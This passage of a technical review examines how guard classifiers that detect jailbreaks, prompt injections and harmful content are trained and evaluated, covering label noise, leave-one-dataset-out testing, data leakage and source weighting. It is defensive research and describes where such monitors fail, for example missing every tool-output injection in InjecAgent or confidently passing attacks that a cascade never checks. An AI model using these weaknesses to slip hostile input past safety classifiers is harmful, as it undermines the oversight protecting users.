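| Responses, WildGuardTest | 0.753 | 0.511 |
| Responses, XSTest | 0.789 | 0.521 |
| Prompts, WildGuardTest | 0.816 | 0.787 |
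| Prompts, OpenAI moderation set | 0.789 | 0.793 |

The response scores fell sharply because the conversation labels marked refusals as harmful. If a user asks how to mail a bomb and the chatbot declines, annotators correctly call the conversation unsafe. Copying that label to the response teaches the classifier that "I can't help with that" is harmful. The classifier learns to judge the response by the prompt, and then flags refusals in the test sets. The prompt scores changed little, as expected, because the jury did not change the prompt labels.

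Those prompt labels have a milder version of the same fault, because a harmless question that drew a harmful answer from Mistral-7B also gets the conversation's unsafe label. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a prompt able to elicit an unsafe response should count as unsafe. That makes sense for a jailbreak, but much less for an ordinary question to a model with little safety training.

The team also tried labeling responses with WildGuard alone. The resulting classifier scored 0.926 on XSTest and averaged 0.824 over the four tests, almost the same as WildGuard's own 0.828. The best version with jury labels and no additional kinds of training data averaged 0.813. The WildGuard labels could be more accurate, but Rao and colleagues also built three of the four tests. A classifier that learned their definition of harm should do well on those three even if other people would define harm differently.

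### A middle label for disputed items

Alibaba's Qwen team gave its Qwen3Guard models a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on which policy one follows. An operator can count controversial items as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode) without retraining the model.

Few items were labelled controversial at first, so the team generated the label automatically. It divided its 1.19 million training samples into two halves and trained two models on the first half, one with a larger share of safe samples and one with a larger share of unsafe samples. Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked an item as controversial if they disagreed on it. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Its report is inconsistent about which mixture makes a model strict, but this doesn't affect which items are labelled controversial.

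A simplified calculation shows what the method selects. Suppose a classifier trained on the original data outputs accurate probabilities. Doubling the number of harmful examples doubles the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), so the new model flags anything with an original *p* above 1/3. Doubling the harmless examples halves the odds, and that model flags only items with *p* above 2/3. The controversial items are those in between. (The team tuned its actual ratios on validation data.)

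If a locked-car prompt is labeled harmful in 300 examples and harmless in 200, *p* is 0.6 and the prompt becomes controversial, as it should. If the counts are 300 and 100, *p* is 0.75 and the prompt stays harmful. Whether a prompt becomes controversial therefore still depends on how many examples each source supplied. The method will also pick out prompts that are merely hard for the models to classify, such as those with unfamiliar slang, even if no two policies disagree about them.

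The report compares versions of the four-billion-parameter model with and without the middle label. The averages below cover all seven prompt test sets, including two not shown:

| F1 on prompts (%) | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
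| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average of seven | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Loose mode scores about ten points higher than the two-label model on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set, and strict mode scores nearly five points higher on Aegis 1.0. But neither mode has a higher average than the two-label model. The average rises to 89.4 only if one picks the better mode for each test set after seeing the scores.

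The Qwen team calculates its headline results in this way, and says so. The largest model's average of 90.0 on English prompts would fall to about 86 if either mode were used throughout, slightly below the 87.0 scored by PolyGuard, a competing guard model. The comparison is also a little unfair to the two-label model, which gets one threshold while the three-label model gets two settings.

Still, the middle label makes disagreements between policies visible and easy to adjust for. The model can't choose between strict and loose from the text alone, but someone with a new source needs only a clear policy or a modest number of labelled examples to make that choice.

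Aegis 2.0 also had a middle label, but its annotators assigned it directly, marking unclear cases "Needs Caution". This was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled items. Ghosh and colleagues counted all of these as safe for training, which made 52% of the human-labelled items unsafe. Counting them as unsafe would have raised this to 65%. They left the stricter version for future work, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

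### Dropping or settling disputed items

Builders who don't want a third label can discard disputed items. This removes many plain labelling errors, and a large pool will still have enough data left. But it also removes borderline cases, which are the ones a classifier most needs help with. Discarding disputed items from a test set makes the test easier. Rao and colleagues dropped WildGuardTest items on which no two of the three annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an option.

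*Shieldstral* dropped training items when a language model disagreed with the dataset's label. This could work against its aim of preserving each dataset's own rule. If a strict dataset labels the locked-car prompt harmful and the language model doesn't, the filter may remove an example that shows how strict the dataset's rule is. The filter would be safer if the language model judged each item by the dataset's rule instead of its own.

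Mo and colleagues used three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) to label every item in GuardZoo. They accepted a label only when all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which happened for 20,133 items. Paid annotators decided the other 12,327, using written definitions and examples from the original datasets. Dropping those items would have removed 38% of the collection, though some of the disagreements must have been over the category rather than over whether the item was harmful.

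This is probably the most careful of these procedures, and it also makes it possible to test models on sources excluded from training. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned existing guard models on seven of the nine sources, leaving out ToxicChat and the OpenAI moderation set. Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, had an F1 of 90.5% on unseen items from the seven sources and 66.1% on the two others. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.3% to 36.9%.

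Because the same procedure labelled all nine sources, conflicting labels are unlikely to explain most of this drop in F1. Some of it comes from the smaller share of harmful items in the two held-out sources, which lowers F1 even for an equally good classifier. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell much less, from 89.0% to 81.5%, but the 81.5% comes mostly from classifying harmless items correctly. It found only about 23% to 35% of the harmful ones, an estimate calculated from the reported scores.

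Fine-tuning may also have lowered the scores. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 46.4% on the two held-out sources after training on GuardZoo. Before that training, in the Qwen team's own tests, it scored 69.5% on ToxicChat and 68.3% on the OpenAI set in strict mode, and more than 80% on both in loose mode. Those tests used the original labels, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the new labels alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

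## Holding out whole datasets

Mo and colleagues held out the same two sources every time, so their results don't show how the guard models would have done on any of the other seven. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) holds out every source in turn. For a pool *S* of *K* sources, it gives *K* scores:

$$\text{LODO}_i = s(S \setminus \{D_i\},\, D_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, K$$

As before, *s*(*T*, *D*) is the score on *D* of a classifier trained on *T*. The procedure has six steps:

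1. Split each source once into a training part and a test part.
2. Pick a source *D*<sub>i</sub> and remove all of it from the pool, along with any source closely related to it.
3. Train on the training parts of the remaining sources, and use only those parts to choose the model, the source weights and the threshold.
4. Score the finished classifier on the test part of *D*<sub>i</sub>, once.
5. Put *D*<sub>i</sub> back and repeat with the next source.
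6. Train one more classifier on the full pool and score it on every test part.

The last step gives the in-pool scores. The remaining gap for each source is its in-pool score minus its LODO score. Both scores have to come from the same test part, or the gap may only mean that one sample was harder.

### Keeping the held-out source out of every decision

It's easy to break the rule in step 3 without training on *D*<sub>i</sub>. Suppose a team tries twenty sets of source weights, scores each on *D*<sub>i</sub> and reports the best. If all twenty have a true score of 0.80, and chance moves each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measured score will average about 0.84. The extra four points would come entirely from picking the highest of twenty noisy scores.

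Choosing the threshold this way can inflate the score even more. In Fomin's LODO results, the threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 for two of the held-out datasets and 0.73 for another. Across all held-out predictions, F1 was 0.793 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.848 at the best threshold, which was found afterwards. Someone applying the classifier to unfamiliar text has no labels for finding that better threshold, so 0.793 is the fairer estimate.

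A team that really needs to compare settings can hold out a second source for the purpose. For each setting, it trains without *D*<sub>i</sub> and *D*<sub>j</sub>, scores on *D*<sub>j</sub>, and averages over every choice of *D*<sub>j</sub>. It then retrains the winning setting without *D*<sub>i</sub> alone and scores that classifier on *D*<sub>i</sub>. A classifier trained without A and B can help choose the settings for both A's test and B's, so *J* settings require

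$$J \cdot \frac{K(K-1)}{2} + K$$

training runs. With 17 sources and five settings, that is 697 runs. Most teams would do better to fix the settings in advance. They could also choose settings on a random sample of the remaining sources, but that favours whatever works best inside the pool.

### Checking ancestry

A held-out source can also get into training through another part of the same dataset. Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard on five public prompt sets, including AegisSafetyTest, the test portion of Aegis 1.0. But WildGuardTrain includes prompts from AegisSafetyTrain, the training portion. Even if none of the test prompts were in WildGuardTrain, they come from the same collection as some of its training prompts, so WildGuard's score on AegisSafetyTest is much closer to an in-pool score than to a held-out one.

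AegisSafetyTest is also the only one of the five sets on which WildGuard beat all six other systems, with an F1 of 89.4% against 84.8% for the runner-up. WildGuard leads GPT-4 by 1.5 points averaged over the five sets, but by 0.6 points when AegisSafetyTest is excluded.

Prompts are only one thing that two datasets can share. An ancestry check should compare every held-out source with the training sources on four points:

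- **Prompts.** AegisSafetyTest and WildGuardTrain draw on the same collection.
- **Responses.** Rao and colleagues also tested WildGuard on XSTest prompts with new responses. The models that wrote those responses were the same ones that had written responses for WildGuardTrain.
- **Labels.** Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained classifiers on 14 sources and held out two benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. Seven automated judges voted on each training label, and two of the seven followed the judging rules of those same two benchmarks.
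- **Method.** Fomin's collection includes Gandalf and Mosscap, two sets of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot. Both use the same system prompt, so he merged them and held them out together. That reduced his 18 datasets to 17 for LODO.

Splits within a single source need the same care. Jeon and colleagues ran their training prompts on up to 16 language models, using several attack techniques, so one question could appear in many rows. They kept all the rows for a question on the same side of every split, because a classifier could otherwise memorise the question and appear to have judged the response.

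Ordinary duplicates need checking too. In Fomin's audit, 10.5% of the data turned out to be exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. He argues that LODO eliminates this leak, but it doesn't. If a prompt is in both A and B, holding out A leaves B's copy in the training pool. His LODO scores on harmless datasets are therefore probably a little too high. (He is right that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap.)

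When a held-out dataset shares prompts with training sources, it's often better to remove only the shared prompts than to follow the simpler rule of holding out all related sources together. WildGuardTrain, both versions of Aegis and BeaverTails all contain HH-RLHF prompts, so holding them out as one group would leave many pools with little to train on. To test on Aegis 2.0, a team could instead drop the 9,248 HH-RLHF prompts from WildGuardTrain, about 11% of its items, and keep the rest. It would have to drop BeaverTails entirely if all its prompts derive from HH-RLHF.

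### Fomin's experiment

Fomin's study runs this full procedure on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or document that an AI system will read. The harmless prompts include office emails and ordinary requests for help.

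He trained a linear classifier on the activations of an existing language model instead of fine-tuning a guard model. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally, and he recorded them for each prompt at one layer and at the end of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 4,096 numbers per prompt. A logistic regression then learns one weight for each number and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious. Training each classifier takes minutes, so repeating it for every held-out dataset is practical.

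Fomin compared LODO with five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset therefore appears on both sides of the split. He repeated the comparison with activations from four language models:

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC under LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
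| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) The four models look almost identical under cross-validation but differ clearly under LODO. Size helps only up to a point. In a partial test, Llama-3.3-70B, which is almost nine times as large as Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUC of 0.910 under LODO.

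Fomin chose the layer for this table by its LODO accuracy, so the held-out datasets influenced the choice of classifier. This choice can matter a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven combinations of layer and position he tried. For that model he reported the final layer by default, even though another was slightly better. For the other three models, the LODO scores are probably slightly too high and the true gaps slightly larger.

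Six datasets came with official test sets, which allow a comparison dataset by dataset. These accuracies are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when in the pool | Accuracy when held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
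| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

When Enron, a collection of office emails, is in the training pool, the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred of its emails. That rises to about one in six when Enron is held out, which would make the classifier useless as an email filter. Holding out the safeguard dataset barely affects performance on it. The other sources may cover its attacks well, or some of them may be closely related to it in ways the search for duplicates missed.

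Similar datasets can get very different scores. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist largely of direct harmful requests, yet the classifier flagged 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. Together they have 920 prompts, less than 1% of the pool, so a classifier tested on one of them had very few plain harmful requests to learn from. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.4% of the two sets combined, while the linear classifier flagged 69.7% under LODO. Unless Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on these public prompts, the low HarmBench score is probably due more to the shortage of similar prompts in the pool than to the difficulty of the HarmBench prompts.

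The difficulty of a held-out dataset also depends on the language model. InjecAgent is a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. The classifier caught 98.9% of them with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

### Recognising the source

Fomin's explanation is that the classifier partly learns to recognise datasets. He trained a separate classifier to name the dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the Llama safety classifier. It reached the 96.6% mentioned earlier with more detailed features extracted from those activations. Chance would be about 5.6%. Recognising the dataset is enough to label an example correctly in 11 of the 17 datasets, because six are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless.

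Information about which dataset an example came from is hard to remove. When Fomin deleted the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset, LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of what identifies a dataset must also help to identify an attack. He also deleted 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. He doesn't claim to prove that shortcuts cause the gap. Reweighting the sources didn't close the gap either.

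Fomin argues that the gap is not just an artefact of the eleven one-class datasets, because it is still 12.5 points on five mixed datasets, which each contain both malicious and harmless prompts. Across those five, it ranges from 3.4 to 22.2 points. He left out a sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious, and reports that including it would raise the gap to 41.1 points.

The average gap of 41.1 points can't come from the main experiment. The classifier was right on 63.1% of BIPIA when that dataset was held out, so BIPIA's gap can't exceed 36.9 points, and an average of gaps that are all below 37 can't reach 41.1. The 12.5 figure therefore probably comes from a different set-up too. But the four mixed datasets in the dataset table (safeguard, deepset, qualifire and jayavibhav) have an average gap of 11.8 points, which supports a figure of about that size.

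This only partly answers the objection. If the one-class sources stayed in the training pool, the classifier could still have learned from them to recognise which dataset an example came from, and then done badly on mixed datasets. A cleaner test would train and test only on mixed datasets.

### How far Fomin's results extend

Most of Fomin's malicious prompts are attempts to take control of an AI system, and few are about subjects such as hate speech, self-harm or fraud. He also didn't classify responses. The lesson about in-pool scores very likely applies to other safety classifiers, but the 8.4-point figure may not.

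Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, which might help it learn a more general idea of harm or might give it more ways to fit the quirks of each source. Fomin also trained a small neural network on the same activations as the linear classifier. The network was more flexible, but its AUC under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation was lower, at 0.841 compared with 0.912. This is a reason not to assume that fine-tuned guard models will do better, but it is only weak evidence that they will do worse.

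The AUC under LODO has its own flaw, because it pools predictions from 17 classifiers whose scores may not be comparable. In an invented example with two held-out datasets, one classifier gives an attack in dataset A a score of 0.4 and a harmless prompt in A 0.1. Another gives an attack in dataset B 0.9 and a harmless prompt in B 0.5. Each classifier ranks its own dataset perfectly, so both AUCs are 1. But the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because one of the four pairs of attack and harmless prompt is in the wrong order: A's attack scores 0.4 and B's harmless prompt scores 0.5.

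Cross-validation hardly has this problem, since its five classifiers train on nearly the same data. Part of the 8.4 points could therefore come from mismatched scales, and the wide range of best thresholds makes that more likely. But mismatched scales can't explain the whole gap, because AUC also varied widely within single mixed datasets, where one classifier gives all the scores. It ranged from 0.994 on safeguard to 0.655 on BIPIA, which is not much better than guessing.

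The accuracy table avoids pooling across datasets, but its two columns use different prompts. The in-pool accuracy comes from each dataset's official test set, and the held-out accuracy comes from the sample in Fomin's benchmark. For mosscap, these contain 27,728 and 10,114 prompts respectively. The official deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so the in-pool accuracy there has a standard error of nearly four points, and the 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. Sampling is unlikely to explain gaps of 16 to 25 points on thousands of prompts.

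Finally, the single-source baseline that Fomin left out, without which the pooling gain is unknown, would have taken only 17 more logistic regressions.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers

The drop can be even larger for fine-tuned classifiers. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned language models with older methods that run on an ordinary processor. The older methods represent a prompt by how often certain words or short strings of characters appear in it. LightGBM, for example, feeds these counts to many decision trees.

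One study collected nine public sources of jailbreaks and harmful requests. Its first test mixed all nine and split the examples at random. Its second test trained on four sources and tested on the other five, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The second test used a single fixed split, whereas full leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation would hold out each source in turn.

| Classifier | F1, all nine sources mixed | F1, five sources held out | Share of held-out attacks flagged |
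|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word and character counts) | 0.960 | 0.114 | 6% |
| LightGBM (word and character counts) | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (fine-tuned) | 0.963 | 0.645 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B (fine-tuned) | 0.974 | 0.795 | 67% |

With the five sources held out, LightGBM misses about three-quarters of the attacks and the fine-tuned language model, Gemma, misses a third. The gap is much smaller on the mixed test, where LightGBM does almost as well as Gemma and takes little compute. The wider gap on held-out sources is what one would expect if word-count methods depend on vocabulary that doesn't appear in the new sources, while a pretrained language model can represent different words with similar meanings in similar ways.

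The held-out F1 scores can mislead because 3,196 of the 3,296 test prompts are malicious. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score 0.985, higher than all four classifiers. The share of attacks flagged is more informative, but it doesn't count false alarms. The test set has only 100 harmless prompts, all from one source, which is too few to measure false alarms well.

Comparing scores on the same test prompts gives a better estimate of the remaining gap. When Majhi and colleagues trained on the mixture of all nine sources and tested on the five, Gemma's F1 was 0.997 and DeBERTa's was 0.969, which would make the remaining gaps 0.20 and 0.32. But the true gaps are likely to be smaller, because both models had probably trained on most of the test prompts. The training set contains 70% of the mixture's prompts, and the test seems to use nearly all the prompts from the five sources.

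The same problem may explain the study's most impressive held-out result. Mamba-130M, a small language model with a different architecture, had an F1 of 0.981 on the five sources. Majhi and colleagues used one version of the model for both the mixed and the held-out tests. Its score is also close to those of Gemma and DeBERTa after training on all nine sources. If Mamba also trained on the mixture, its 0.981 isn't a held-out score. The team also chose the version by its average F1 over test sets that included the held-out one, although a later check found that choosing on validation data would have changed little. Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

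The classifiers were often confident in their errors on new sources, and a system that sends only uncertain cases to a larger model can't catch those errors. Majhi and colleagues built such a system, in which LightGBM passed a prompt to Mamba if it scored the prompt between 0.35 and 0.65. They report that LightGBM confidently classified 72% of the held-out attacks as harmless. That figure must be too high, because it includes 397 attacks that Mamba later caught, and Mamba only sees the uncertain cases. The true share is at most about 60%, which would still mean that Mamba never checked more than half of the attacks.

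Jeon and colleagues ran a much larger held-out test of classifiers that judge responses. They fine-tuned two versions of Ettin, with 150 million and 400 million parameters. Ettin is an encoder, a language model that reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. The two held-out benchmarks supplied 1,400 prompts. Four language models answered each prompt under four attack techniques and two randomness settings, which gave 42,899 examples after excluding failures. Two of the four models had also written responses for the training data, so the responses were less new than the prompts.

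They chose thresholds on validation data from the training sources, as step 3 requires. The smaller encoder had an F1 of 0.547 and the larger one 0.449. Both AUCs were above 0.92, so the encoders ranked the examples fairly well. The larger encoder flagged 85% of the harmful examples, but only 30% of what it flagged was harmful. When harmful examples are rare, even a good ranking can give a low F1, because wrongly flagging a small share of the many harmless examples can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

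The reported precision, recall and flagging rates imply that only about 5% of the examples are harmful, which is hard to reconcile with benchmarks made largely to test dangerous requests. Jeon and colleagues say that each response inherited the label of its prompt. That would repeat the mistake that Ghosh and colleagues found with conversation labels, since a refusal of a harmful request would count as harmful. But it would also make harmful examples common, so either the labels came from somewhere else or the description leaves out a step. Until that is clear, an F1 of 0.547 is hard to interpret.

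The smaller encoder's F1 rose to 0.800 on a subset where the judges strongly agreed. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels are the main problem. Noisy labels may be part of the problem, but dropping disputed examples also makes the test easier. The researchers report no in-pool F1 and no single-source baseline, so their results don't show how large the gap between in-pool and held-out performance remains or how much pooling helped.

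The most useful of these results for a pool builder are Majhi and colleagues' fixed split and Mo and colleagues' test on their two held-out sources. Both groups found large drops after fine-tuning on several sources. But each result depends on a single choice of what to hold out, and Fomin's held-out accuracies, which range from 42.8% to 99.6%, show how much that choice can matter.

### What the runs cost

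LODO needs *K* training runs for *K* sources. Each run leaves out one source, so if source *i* has *n*<sub>i</sub> items and the whole pool has *N*, the total number of training items is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (N - n_i) = (K-1)N$$

Training the full-pool classifier adds another *N* items. Measuring the pooling gain requires *K* more classifiers, each trained on a single source, but their training sets total only *N* items. The complete experiment therefore takes about *K* + 1 times as much compute as training the full-pool classifier once. A team with enough compute for LODO nearly always has enough for the single-source baselines.

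The complete experiment would take five training runs for GuardReasonerTrain, which has four datasets and 127,544 items, and 54 for GuardSet, which has 53 entries in its training list. Doing 54 runs is trivial with a logistic regression but prohibitive for most teams if each run means fine-tuning a large model.

If a team sorts the 53 entries into six families of related sources and holds out one family at a time, the complete experiment takes seven passes instead of 54. The team can start with the related sources found by the ancestry check, since those have to leave the pool together anyway. It can then group the remaining sources by type, such as real chats or role-play jailbreaks.

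Holding out a whole family of datasets makes the test harder, because the classifier trains on nothing closely related to the test text. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack, for example, accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points. Families can also differ greatly in size. WildJailbreak supplies about two-thirds of GuardSet's harmful items, so a classifier trained without it might do worse simply because it has less training data. To check, the team can train another classifier on a random sample of the full pool that matches the reduced pool's counts of harmful and harmless items, and use that classifier for the in-pool score.

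Another way to save money is to run full LODO with linear classifiers on a language model's activations, then fine-tune only for the sources with the largest gaps. The activations should come from the model that the team plans to fine-tune. A team that screened with Llama-3.1-8B would have ruled out InjecAgent as a concern, but with Qwen-3.5-2B the same method missed every attack in it.

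## Setting the weight of each source

A team that pools several sources has to decide how much each one should count in training. By default every example counts equally, so the largest sources have the most weight. In GuardSet, WildJailbreak supplies 70,000 of the 200,314 training items, which gives it about 35% of the total weight.

A source's weight is the share of the training loss that it receives. If source *i* has *n*<sub>i</sub> examples and weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, and the *K* weights add up to 1, training minimises

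$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \cdot \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell(\theta;\, x_{ij},\, y_{ij})$$

Here θ is the classifier's parameters and ℓ is the loss on one text *x* with label *y*. Each example from source *i* therefore has weight *w*<sub>i</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub>.

A team can get the same effect on average by picking a source with probability *w*<sub>i</sub>, then picking a random example from that source. *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for adjusting training data while a language model trains, treats sampling probabilities for whole sources and loss multipliers for single examples as separate tools.

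### Weights based on size

Three common rules differ only in the exponent α in

$$w_i = \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k n_k^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 1, each source keeps its natural proportion. With α = 0, every source gets the same total weight, so an example's weight is proportional to 1/*n*<sub>i</sub>. Square-root weighting uses α = ½, which makes an example's weight proportional to 1/√*n*<sub>i</sub>. A team can also cap large sources by using at most *c* examples from each.

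The sizes in Fomin's collection make the differences concrete. Before he holds any source out, it has 105,034 examples in 17 sources. The largest is BIPIA, with 15,000 examples, and the smallest is HarmBench, with 400:

| Rule | BIPIA's weight | HarmBench's weight | One HarmBench example relative to one BIPIA example | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 14.3% | 0.4% | 1 | 105,034 |
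| Square root | 10.3% | 1.7% | 6.1 | about 84,000 |
| Equal weight per source | 5.9% | 5.9% | 37.5 | about 27,000 |
| Cap of 2,000 | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1 (for those kept) | 26,555 |

Under square-root weighting, BIPIA's total weight is still 6.1 times HarmBench's.

The last column estimates how uneven weights affect random error. If *v* is the weight of an example, a weighted average over the pool has about as much random error as a plain average over (Σ*v*)²/Σ*v*² examples, which is the effective number of examples. Equal weighting keeps all 105,034 examples, but the effective number is about 27,000 because a few hundred prompts from the smallest sources get so much of the weight. Square-root weighting more than quadruples HarmBench's share and reduces the effective number by only a fifth. A cap of 2,000 gives HarmBench a slightly smaller share and discards three-quarters of the pool, though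 it saves computing time.

Equal weighting also repeats examples from small datasets many times. If a team draws 105,034 examples this way, each HarmBench prompt will appear about 15 times and a typical BIPIA prompt less than once on average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that giving small datasets too much weight may cause overfitting. A guard model trained 15 times on the same 400 prompts may well memorise them.

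### Balancing classes and categories

A team can balance the labels instead of the sources. If the pool has *N* examples in *C* classes and class *c* contains *n*<sub>c</sub> of them, each example in that class gets weight *N*/(*C* · *n*<sub>c</sub>). *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for AI agents, balances the labels by sampling. Its training set has 7,000 records, half safe and half unsafe, drawn from a pool of 10,815.

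The same formula works for categories of harm, as long as the sources share a taxonomy. Category balancing can unintentionally give a source a lot of weight. If only one dataset covers fraud, for example, it receives the whole weight of the fraud category, no matter how few examples it has or how bad its labels are.

### Raising the weight of the worst source

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss:

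$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{i}\, L_i(\theta)$$

where *L*<sub>i</sub> is the average loss on group *i*. In simplified form, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(η*L*<sub>i</sub>) after every training step and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The number η sets how fast they move. Suppose two sources start at 0.5 each, with losses of 0.9 and 0.3. With η = 1, the new weights are about 0.65 and 0.35.

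A low training loss on a small group may not carry over to new text. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also propose adding *C*/√*n*<sub>i</sub> to each group's loss, where *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant that the developer tunes. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.1 to HarmBench's loss and 0.016 to BIPIA's, so HarmBench, the smaller source, gets more weight than it would based on its loss alone.

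Bad labels are a problem for this method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a group with very noisy labels either keeps a high loss or makes the model overfit to the noise. So the method would probably give more and more weight to the Facebook comments in which "Nonsense" counts as overtly aggressive.

*Physical AI* describes Re-Mix, a partial remedy from robotics that weights each source by how far its loss exceeds a reference model's loss on the same source. Suppose a source with contradictory labels has a loss of 0.90 and a reference loss of 0.85, while a well-labelled source has a loss of 0.50 and a reference loss of 0.20. Group DRO would raise the weight of the badly labelled source, whereas Re-Mix would favour the well-labelled one because there is more left to learn from it. Re-Mix's gains on one large robotics dataset were limited, and none of the work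 discussed here tests it on safety data.

When the groups are sources, Group DRO protects against any new mixture of those sources, but a new dataset usually isn't a mixture of the old ones. A classifier that labels text by recognising its source will also have a low loss on every one-class source, so Group DRO won't upweight those sources.

### What reweighting did in Fomin's experiment

Fomin tried seven interventions, though not Group DRO. The table shows the change in LODO accuracy, with class balancing in two versions. All the results are for Llama-3.1-8B except the last:

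| Intervention | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Equal weight per source | −1.0 |
| Square-root weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Balancing classes across the pool | −0.1 |
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4, unstable |
| Projecting out source directions | −1.75 |
| Zeroing suspect features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

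None of the weighting rules helped, but Fomin had already capped most sources at 10,000 examples. Mosscap alone contains about 224,000 attempts to extract a password. Without the cap, and with the other sources unchanged, it would have made up about 70% of the pool. The experiment therefore shows only that further balancing didn't help once the cap had removed the worst imbalance, not that a team can safely leave a source like Mosscap at full size.

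The class-balancing result is even less informative, because his standard classifier already balanced the classes and 47% of the pool is malicious, which left little to correct.

The average may also hide improvements on small sources. It appears to weight each held-out dataset by its size, so BIPIA counts 37.5 times as much as HarmBench in the result, as it does in the default training. Suppose a weighting rule raised accuracy on HarmBench by 20 points and lowered it on BIPIA by one. The size-weighted average would fall by 0.07 points, while a plain average over the 17 sources would rise by 1.1. Equal weighting could plausibly raise accuracy on HarmBench, since it gives AdvBench's direct harmful requests much more influence when HarmBench is held out. Fomin reports only the overall change for the weighting rules.

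He compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap between cross-validation and LODO, but that gap is in AUC and the changes seem to be in accuracy, so the comparison is rough. Still, changes of a point or less, mostly in the wrong direction, are poor evidence for any of these rules.

### Removing information about the source

The other three interventions are meant to stop the classifier from using a text's source at all. Domain-adversarial training adds a second model, the critic, which is trained to predict where a text came from. The main model is trained to represent texts in a way that improves its own classification and makes the critic less accurate.

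An early example in moderation is the system behind OpenAI's moderation API, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It was trained on public datasets, synthetic text and production data, meaning text that customers sent to OpenAI's models. The public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. The production texts were much longer, and classifiers trained on public data did badly on them. One version of the system gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets.

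The team used square-root weighting at one stage, to pick a more varied set of production texts for annotators to label. It also tuned the mixture of public and production data by hand. The adversarial training came on top of that, with the objective

$$\min_{\theta_z,\,\theta_c} \left\{ L_c + \lambda \max_{\theta_d} L_d \right\}$$

$$L_d = \left|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{public}}\, f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{production}}\, f_d(f_z(x)) \,\right|$$

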